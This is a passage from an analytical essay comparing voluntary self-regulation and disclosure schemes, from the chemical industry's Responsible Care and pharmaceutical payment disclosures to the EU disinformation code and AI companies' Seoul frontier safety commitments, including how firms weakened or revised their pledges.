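The US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in October 1989. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* cites polls in which the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's trade association required its members to take part in Responsible Care.

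Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, none of which set a target for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

Each year members assessed their own progress and sent the association the result, signed by their chief executive. No outsider had to verify it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

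Members also had to make their environmental and safety policies public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a 1992 test of this requirement, in which the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, called 192 member plants with nine questions. Of these plants, 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, which is about 10% of the plants called. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the group repeated the calls in 1998, only 25% of plants were willing and able to share the required information. Some callers may have reached the wrong person, but these results are the closest we have to a completeness rate for Responsible Care.

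### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could check Responsible Care because US plants above a certain size have been legally required since 1987 to report their emissions of listed chemicals to a federal register, the Toxic Release Inventory. The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of these firms in Responsible Care rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

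Raw emissions would have been misleading, because a large plant emits more than a small one and some chemicals are far more toxic than others. King and Lenox therefore built their measure in steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency reporting. For arsenic this is one pound and for isopropyl alcohol 5,000 pounds, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
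2. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry that year.
3. They scored the plant on the difference between its actual and predicted emissions.
4. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from one year to the next.

Firms that emitted more than predicted and firms in dirtier branches of the industry were more likely to be members in 1990. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4.

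When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the estimate was still negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This comparison relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care had done harm, and more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster.

They also compared the years before and after the launch, and found that non-members' yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggested that the scheme may have drawn attention to the firms outside it. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could have truthfully reported large cuts in pollution. Readers could easily have credited Responsible Care for those cuts, even though emissions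 fell at least as fast among non-members.

### Correcting for who joined

Members were dirtier from the start, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Firms with the most difficult pollution problems may have joined to get help, in which case their slow progress might reflect those problems rather than the scheme. Selection bias could also work in the opposite direction if the firms that joined had already planned to clean up.

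Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but don't directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to end up in the scheme even though nothing else has changed there. A change in pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana should therefore reflect the effect of membership. The method fails if what Dow learns in New Jersey also makes it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

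The published study, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the scheme. Pollution among all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would offset roughly four years of that decline.

That figure is less certain than it looks. The earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In an ordinary regression, members' pollution per employee was about 20% higher than non-members', but instrumental variables cut the difference to between 3% and 5%, so most of the apparent harm came from which firms had joined. The two versions disagree about whether Responsible Care made pollution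 worse, but neither found that it reduced pollution on average.

The same researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that firms had to report to the federal safety regulator because they killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the scheme, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100 plants. The first estimate is more than four times the second, so the 69% shouldn't be quoted alone.

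A scheme may reduce accidents but not pollution because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions. A company may welcome advice on safety but ignore advice on emissions. The reduction in accidents may also have been temporary. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They thought the scheme might have helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

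### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association decided to require independent certification from 2005. Members had to complete their first certification by the end of 2007 and must renew it every three years.

Researchers have tested the change by comparing members with non-members before and after 2005. If both groups cut emissions by 10%, the estimated effect of certification is zero, because members would probably have improved as much without it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) applied this method to 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the probability or severity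 of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Some older references are more positive about Responsible Care. The 2014 draft of the accident study cited a 2013 working paper as evidence that members had cut pollution more after certification, but the same team's 2019 article doesn't support this. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care to "achieve its promise". The later results for emissions and accidents hardly support that conclusion.

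A likely reason for the disappointing results is that certification covers a company's management system. The codes prescribed procedures and let firms set their own targets, so a plant with modest targets and good paperwork could pass. An auditor would have to check emissions to catch a plant that follows every procedure but pollutes as much as before. Nobody seems to have repeated the Public Interest Research Group's calls since 2005, so it is unclear whether certification made members more open.

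Studies of ISO 14001, an audited standard, have been more positive. Li and colleagues cite two that found improvements at certified plants. But firms with poor practices may never apply for certification, whereas Responsible Care introduced audits after most members had joined. Responsible Care is therefore a tougher and arguably fairer test of what audits do, though unwilling members could still leave the association.

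### Payments to doctors in Britain and Japan

Drug companies pay doctors to advise them and speak at conferences, and they cover doctors' costs of attending. These payments can bias prescribing and research, so many countries want them disclosed. In most of Europe, the industry discloses them under its own codes, based on rules the European trade federation adopted in 2013.

British drug companies publish their payments to healthcare professionals and organisations in a central database, Disclosure UK, run by the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry. For 2015, the database's first year, 52 of the association's 53 members reported payments to hospitals and other healthcare organisations, according to *Analysis of Pharmaceutical Industry Payments to UK Health Care Organizations in 2015*. Another 49 companies that weren't members took part. Mulinari and Ozieranski (2018), in *Disclosure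 of payments by pharmaceutical companies to healthcare professionals*, counted 54,910 payments to individual professionals that year, worth about £51 million.

The weakness is that a doctor can refuse to be named, and the company still meets its obligation by adding the payment to an anonymous total. PharmaTimes' *Just 55% of healthcare professionals disclosing pharma payments* reported a finding by the research organisation RAND Europe that only 55% of recipients had agreed to publication for 2015. The figure later rose to around two-thirds. The exemption works much like client consent under the Equator Principles, except that the database shows how much money went to unnamed recipients.

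The consent rate probably overstates the share of the money that the public can trace to named people. The head of the British association told The BMJ that the people with the largest payments had been less likely to consent. If 55 out of 100 doctors consented and received £500 each, while the other 45 received £1,500 each, the public could link £27,500 out of £95,000 to a name, or 29%. Mulinari and Ozieranski proposed a standard consent rate that readers could compare across years, companies and countries, and said Britain should consider a law if the gaps persisted.

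Comparing the UK with Japan makes it possible to separate the effect of disclosure rules from the effect of enforcement. *International comparison of pharmaceutical industry payment disclosures in the UK and Japan* (Ozieranski, Saito and colleagues, 2023) describes both countries' schemes. The British industry association reviews compliance every year, and a complaints authority within it publishes its rulings, charges companies that break the code and can reprimand them publicly. The Japanese association treats its disclosure guidelines as voluntary even for members, and it does not monitor compliance or punish companies that fall short.

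| | Britain | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Industry code | Industry guidelines | Law passed in 2010 |
| Can doctors refuse to be named? | Yes | No | No |
| Who enforces it? | Trade body and its complaints authority | Nobody | Government |
| Where are the payments? | One industry database | Each company's website | One government database |

The share of payments that went to named recipients was three times higher in Japan than in Britain, even though Britain has stronger sanctions. The most obvious explanation is the British consent rule, which allows companies to leave out some names, so they can't be sanctioned for omitting them. The two countries also count different kinds of payment, which may explain part of the difference.

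Britain's data, however, are easier to find, and its published complaints reveal cases where companies under-reported payments or attributed them to the wrong recipient. Japan has no comparable record, so a reader who counted known violations would wrongly conclude that Japanese companies were more accurate.

A good record on one disclosure also doesn't guarantee a good record on another. Companies in Disclosure UK should separately publish their payments to patient organisations. *Under-reported relationship* found such disclosures on only 66 of 108 company websites (61%) for any year from 2012 to 2016. Some of the other 42 companies may have had no payments to report, but their websites didn't make that clear.

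### What a legal duty changes

The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act requires drug and device companies to declare payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, whether or not the recipient agrees. The government publishes these payments in its Open Payments database. The database includes royalties and ownership stakes, which the European industry codes leave out. The European codes covered more professions at first, because the US law didn't extend to nurses until 2022.

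*Accessibility and quality of drug company disclosures of payments to healthcare professionals* (Ozieranski, Martinon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 37 European countries. Of the 30 with industry self-regulation, five had a central industry database. In most of the others, the public had to collect PDF files from individual companies' websites. Of the 15 countries with some form of public regulation, 13 had a central database. The quality of these 13 databases varied a good deal, but the best, in France, was better than the industry-run Disclosure UK.

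Governments probably find it easier than trade associations to put every company in one database, but the British industry has done so without a law. Spain removed professionals' right to refuse disclosure of the payments they received, also without a new law on payments. In 2016 its data protection agency interpreted existing rules in a way that made this disclosure compulsory. Elsewhere the industry had argued that European privacy law required professionals' consent.

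The American evidence that companies disclose payments to doctors is stronger than the evidence that disclosure changes what doctors do. Every payment in Open Payments has a named recipient, but this doesn't prove that companies declare every payment. Publishing payments also doesn't necessarily change prescribing. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* describes an analysis of earlier state-level databases, which found that doctors hardly switched from brand-name drugs to cheaper generics after the databases were introduced.

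### A law that nobody enforced

US law requires researchers to post the results of many clinical trials on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 12 months of collecting the final data on the main outcome, but there is little enforcement. A 2016 rule allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fine those who don't post results, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*.

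Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials that were due to report results. Of these, 1,722 (41%) reported within the one-year deadline. Including late reports, 64% had reported, and the FDA had not fined anyone.

This is a worse filing rate than the 87% that BankTrack found for Equator Principles banks, which had no legal duty to report. The comparison suggests that making a report compulsory isn't enough to get it filed. It doesn't show that the law was counterproductive, because posting trial results takes more work than posting a table of loans.

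Drug companies' odds of reporting trial results on time were about three times those of universities and similar sponsors, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. This pattern fits a lack of staff and practice better than it fits concealment. A large company has staff whose job is to post results, while a university researcher may do it once every few years. Companies also have more commercial reason to hide a bad result, so they would probably do worse than universities if concealment were the main cause.

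In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, Goldacre (2015) called for audits and for holding individuals accountable. He and his colleagues later built a public website that names sponsors with overdue trials. They found no improvement in compliance after mid-2018, although the website was running by then.

Official letters may work better than general publicity. The FDA issued its first public notice of noncompliance in April 2021. Later that year, Reshma Ramachandran and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that the agency had sent only a few dozen preliminary warnings, and that most recipients then submitted their results. The agency may have picked cases that were easy to resolve, but if a letter was enough to get sponsors to submit, many of them could have reported much earlier.

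Reporting seems to be even rarer where no law applies. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 1,468 trials on the American register had no results in October 2020, about 90% of those due to report under the World Health Organization's best practice. Only four of these overdue trials appeared to fall under the US law, though the true number was probably higher because a federal court had ruled that February that the law also covered older trials.

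That 90% is not directly comparable with the 36% of American trials that had not reported, because British universities may regard ClinicalTrials.gov as a secondary place to publish, or publish only in journals. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 46% of 1,091 trials had results on a register, but 69% had a journal article. Within five years, 81% had published results in some form. A missing entry on the register is therefore weak evidence that a university kept its results secret.

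### Online platforms and the EU's code on disinformation

Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the EU's first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. They made several commitments, including making political advertising more transparent and acting against fake accounts, and promised to report on what they had done. The European Commission reviewed the code in 2020 and found that the companies had supplied too little consistent data to judge their progress.

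A much more detailed version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. It introduced a common reporting template, with figures for individual EU countries, and required the largest platforms to report every six months. But signatories could choose which commitments to accept, so two of them could have to report very different things.

All the large platforms filed their first reports in early 2023, but the Commission publicly criticised Twitter's for lacking data and giving no information on its work with fact-checkers. Twitter, now called X, left the code that May. In *But did they really?*, Stephan Mündges and Kirsty Park (2024) checked the large platforms' reports against their commitments and found gaps in both compliance and the information supplied. Outsiders usually can't verify the reported figures because only the platform holds the data.

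On 1 July 2025, the code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Signing remains voluntary, but the act already requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, and auditors must now examine whether signatories kept the commitments they accepted.

Companies cut back their promises before the audits began. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, calculated that the large platforms had together dropped nearly a third of the measures they had accepted in 2022. Some companies argued that certain measures didn't suit their services or duplicated the law. But one would also expect such cuts from firms that face a higher penalty and can still withdraw, either entirely or one commitment at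 a time.

Dropping commitments can make compliance look better. Suppose a platform accepted 100 measures and reported fully on 60 of them. If it then abandons 30 of the measures it had not reported on, its compliance rate rises from 60% to 86% (60 out of 70), although the public learns nothing new. The UN Global Compact's delisting of silent companies creates the same distortion, but here the company itself decides what to remove from the count. A fair comparison would keep counting all the commitments made in 2022.

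It is too early to tell whether the audits have improved the reports. The first audits to cover a full year of the converted code should appear around the end of 2026. The act's binding duties have had a more visible effect. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for defects in its public archive of advertisements and for failing to give researchers access to public data. X had left the voluntary code two and a half years earlier, but it could not opt out of the act while operating in the EU.

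### How far selection explains the results

Selection can bias results in either direction. Dirtier firms joined Responsible Care, which made the scheme look worse than it was. The platforms that stayed in the EU code may have produced better reports than X would have, which would make the code look better than it was.

Laws have selection effects too. Governments tend to legislate after a scandal, when companies are already under pressure to disclose, so some of the improvement after a law might have happened without it. A law may also cover the firms or trials that are easiest to identify.

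A scheme could avoid most of these problems by auditing the reports of a randomly chosen half of its members, then comparing the two groups' reports a year later. None of the schemes discussed here appears to have tried this.

Without such experiments, the evidence for audits depends on what the auditors check. In private equity, reviewers look for specific missing items and companies add them, which improves the reports. In Responsible Care, certifiers looked at management systems, and researchers found no change in emissions or accidents. An audit of a disclosure commitment is therefore likely to improve the disclosure, but there is little reason to assume it will also improve conduct.

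There is less evidence for sanctions, because the organisations that can impose them have seldom done so. King and Lenox describe one exception, the institute that American nuclear power operators set up to police their own safety. It twice gave the government regulator its critical assessment of an operator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from well-informed outsiders. But the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, and either difference could have made cooperation easier.

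Companies can resign from a voluntary scheme but not from a legal duty, so law keeps poor reporters in the count and within a regulator's reach. Even so, more than a third of the trial results that sponsors were legally required to report were missing while the regulator did nothing, so voluntariness can't be the whole cause of the reporting gap. Weak enforcement can't be either, because British drug companies can satisfy both their code and its enforcers while leaving thousands of payments without a name. Stricter penalties would not change that unless the industry first removed doctors' right to refuse to be named.

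## AI safety frameworks promised at the Seoul summit

Most of the older schemes call for a report every year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies each promised to publish a single document by the same date, so counting those that kept the promise should be simple. The UK and South Korean governments announced the pledge, but its text assigns no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for a company that publishes nothing.

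### What the companies promised

The pledge, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, had sixteen signatories at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Samsung, IBM and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The UK government added new names to its list on 7 February, three days before the deadline, so some of these four may have had little time to write a framework.

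The framework had to demonstrate how the company was meeting a list of commitments. In AGORA's copy of the text, each company undertakes:

- to assess the risks of its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give specific examples
- to describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds
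- to set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy the model at all
- to assign responsibility inside the company and explain what part outsiders play

According to a note at the end of the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A company that promises to avoid "unacceptable" risk without defining the term has therefore left out something it agreed to include.

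The companies also promised to be transparent about how they implement these commitments. They should still share any information they withhold under the pledge's confidentiality clause with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". This wording leaves open exactly what they should share and with whom, which Belfield (2025) examined in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* If a company has published nothing about its tests during training, the public can't tell whether it briefed its government or anyone else.

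The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which they define as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. A company whose models are less advanced could argue that it has nothing to report. That argument would justify a short framework better than no framework, since the company could still publish a page explaining that its models do not meet the definition.

### How many companies published, and when

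The non-profit METR keeps an index of AI safety frameworks. In a copy from shortly after the Paris summit, METR listed eleven published frameworks, including a draft from xAI, and seven companies that had published none. It put IBM and Samsung in a separate category because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on users' devices.

In a later copy, METR listed twelve frameworks. NVIDIA had published one and xAI had finished its draft. The six companies with none were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

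| Who is counted, and what counts | On time | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, finished frameworks for severe risks | 9 (56%) | 10 (63%) |
| Original 16, also accepting IBM, Samsung and xAI's draft | 12 (75%) | 12 (75%) |
| All 20, finished frameworks for severe risks | 10 (50%) | 12 (60%) |
| All 20, also accepting IBM, Samsung and xAI's draft | 13 (65%) | 14 (70%) |

The on-time figures are upper limits, because a company that published a few days late could still appear in the earlier copy. OpenAI's framework was labeled "Beta" at the time, so a scorer who excludes xAI's draft might exclude OpenAI's framework too, which would lower the strict on-time rates by another five or six percentage points.

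xAI posted its draft in February 2025 and the final version in August. Depending on whether a draft counts as a published framework, it either met the deadline or missed it by about six months. The latest count hides this, since xAI now looks the same as a company that published a year early. NVIDIA was probably only weeks late. METR (2025) counted nine new policies in its March edition, on top of the three it had compared the previous August, and the total of twelve must have included NVIDIA's.

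The number of companies with published frameworks then stopped rising. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories, including IBM and Samsung, had not kept their promise by that November. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which the research organisation GovAI wrote after Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, still counted twelve companies with frameworks, including Anthropic. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework, so new frameworks from companies it covers would no longer be evidence of voluntary compliance.

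None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) had published a safety framework. But nationality explains only part of the gap, since 12 of the other 17 signatories (71%) had published one. The French company Mistral hadn't, and it later came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Some of the companies that hadn't published may have a framework that the public can't see. For instance, signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI supply one to the EU's AI Office.

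The companies with the most capable models did better. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the five leaders. All five have published, although xAI did so late, so a reader worried about the most dangerous models could fairly put the current publication rate at 100%. Cohere and Naver, which aren't in that group, published by the deadline, so a company didn't need to be at the frontier to write a framework.

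The deadline probably had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. But the summit did not prompt all twelve. Anthropic's dates from September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the pledge to publish required no new document from the company.

### Which promised elements are missing

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not fulfilled all components of the promise, which implies that six (38%) had. Six companies got an F. The same number of original signatories had no framework on the strict count, but the announcement didn't say which companies got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The Midas Project described risk thresholds as vague across all the companies, so 38% may be too high.

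METR compared the frameworks' contents without grading them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records, as of December 2025, which of the twelve contain certain elements. Three of these correspond closely to the Seoul promises:

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Companies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
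| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Six companies have all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. They account for half of the published frameworks and 30% of the twenty signatories. All six were original signatories, so the rate for that group is 6 out of 16, the same as the Midas Project found. The match is partly a coincidence, because the Midas Project counted Meta among the companies that fell short.

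METR credits a company for covering an element, whether in one sentence or ten pages. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI tried to measure how firm and detailed the commitments were. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

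The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, and it includes things that nobody promised in Seoul, such as a chief risk officer and an internal audit, so a median of 18% doesn't mean that the typical company kept 18% of its promise. The researchers also had a connection to G42, an Emirati firm that came third with 24%, because SaferAI had helped write its framework. They disclosed this and published their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether G42 got favourable treatment.

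Companies scored poorly on the few criteria that overlap with the pledge. Under the Seoul text, companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and seek input from trusted outsiders. Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented a process for deciding how much risk it would tolerate, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on this. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantifying the capabilities that would trigger safeguards. Companies typically set the threshold at "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, without explaining how much help is meaningful.

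Some companies were more specific. xAI referred to more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. These definitions describe what the companies want to prevent. A developer also has to decide how likely such a disaster may be before it holds a model back, and no framework gives a figure for that. Two companies could adopt OpenAI's definition and still make opposite decisions about the same model if one accepted a risk of one in a thousand and the other accepted only one in a million.

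It is also unclear whether some of these companies have promised to stop development, and SaferAI and METR evidently disagree. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared SaferAI's top score for a policy of pausing development, which was only 50%. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", but METR had found no condition for halting development in xAI's framework. METR did find such a condition in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft, which scored 25% or less with SaferAI.

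Immature science can't explain all of the low scores. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the best existing provisions add up to 75% and the median was 20%. Companies can copy one another's risk committees and outside audits without a research breakthrough, whereas nobody yet has a good method for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system.

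### Complying by rewriting the promise

Suppose a company has promised to stop training any model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon, unless certain safeguards are ready. Its next model has that ability, and the safeguards aren't ready. The company can stop training, continue and break its promise, or publish a new framework with a higher threshold and then continue. In that last case, anyone who compares its conduct with its current framework will find full compliance.

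The platforms that signed the EU's disinformation code improved their apparent compliance by dropping commitments. An AI developer can do the same by changing a few words in its safety framework, which is harder to notice unless somebody has kept the old version.

The Seoul text allows companies to change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", as long as they explain the changes publicly. Read literally, this lets a company revise even its promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below the thresholds. On that reading, only three broad outcomes stay fixed, such as managing risks "effectively". A stricter reader could object that changing how a company keeps a promise is different from withdrawing it. The wording doesn't settle which reading is right, and nobody has the authority to rule on it.

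There are good reasons to let companies revise. A threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong ability, and a company that had to keep it forever would waste effort on tests that protect nobody. But Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had both weakened some of their wording in 2025 without clear justification:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
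| xAI | Outside experts test its safeguards | It "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Safety arguments "will be updated" after further testing | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for speeding up AI research, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate | Faster than "historical rates" |
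| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils that oversee the framework | "appropriate governance function" |

xAI's draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which Stelling and colleagues report that the final version removed. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities a month before the final version appeared. The timing looks bad, though it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. METR still credits the final version with thresholds, but quotes xAI as describing them as ones it "may utilize". On a simple count of filings, xAI's record improved in August 2025 because a finished framework replaced a draft. The finished framework committed it to less.

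OpenAI's earlier framework included a workstream for finding new categories of risk, and its current one has no equivalent. Companies may still do internally what they no longer promise in public, and Google DeepMind's framework still covers a wider range of risks than its rivals' do. But companies are supposed to explain such changes under the Seoul text. A company that weakens its framework without explaining why has arguably broken the pledge, even if the change itself was sensible.

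Some frameworks can weaken without being rewritten, because they measure a company's risk against that of its competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's current framework lets the company consider how much risk it adds compared with its competitors, and OpenAI's has a similar clause. Suppose three developers each promise to withhold any model that adds substantially to existing dangers. One of them misjudges a dangerous model and releases it. The other two can then release equally dangerous models without breaking their promises, because these add little to the danger from the first.

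Companies defend such clauses by arguing that a developer with fixed thresholds would lose ground to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. Holding back one more model may indeed achieve little if the dangerous ability is available elsewhere. But the argument is weakened because each company judges for itself whether its rivals' models are equally dangerous.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

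Anthropic made the most prominent promise to pause AI development, and withdrew it in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set safeguards for each level. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

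Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer includes a promise to pause unilaterally. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with rules for outside review, and an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as a move from a fixed trigger to more flexible responses. SaferAI's scores and METR's tables refer to version 2.2, so they don't reflect this change. If METR applied the same test today, it might well find all three elements at five companies instead of six.

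Anthropic blamed competition and the lack of regulation. Firstpost quoted the company citing "heightened competition", and Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. This is the free-rider problem again, because a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden.

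Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking in a personal capacity, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and he expected some people to be upset.

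In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He described the main change as allowing Anthropic to release a potentially unsafe model if someone else had done so first.

Karnofsky is right about the text, since anyone who had read the earlier warnings knew that the promise was conditional. But the critics have the better argument about its purpose. A pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and pausing hurts most when competitors are close behind. If a company can withdraw the pledge because competitors are close, outsiders shouldn't have relied on it. Yet Anthropic had benefited from the reputation that came with the pledge for more than two years.

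Anthropic made the most drastic revision, but it came closer than xAI or Google DeepMind to following the procedure that the Seoul text requires for revisions. Stelling and colleagues contrast its "extensive public reasoning" with the unexplained changes at other companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause.

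Version 3.0 also introduced promises that outsiders can follow more easily than the old one. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reproduces the original wording and records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026. Keeping the old wording online makes it harder to change the goal unnoticed. However, Anthropic still sets the goals and decides whether it has met them, and missing one wouldn't oblige it to stop anything.

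Later revisions added some outside control. According to Anthropic, version 3.2, from April 2026, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's board, request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. By July the framework was at version 3.4. An outsider checking whether Anthropic complied with its framework in 2026 must first establish which version applied on which day.

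In November 2026 Anthropic paused anyway, stopping the general release of new advanced models and moving the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the decision and a proposal for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay.

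The delay weakens the argument that no company can slow down alone, since Anthropic did so nine months after making that argument. But six weeks is a limited test. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, though a pause until the safeguards were ready might have lasted much longer. Under the 2023 policy, outsiders could ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether Anthropic had stopped as promised. No published threshold required the 2026 delay, so the company could have skipped it without breaking a promise.

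## Safety reports published with new AI models

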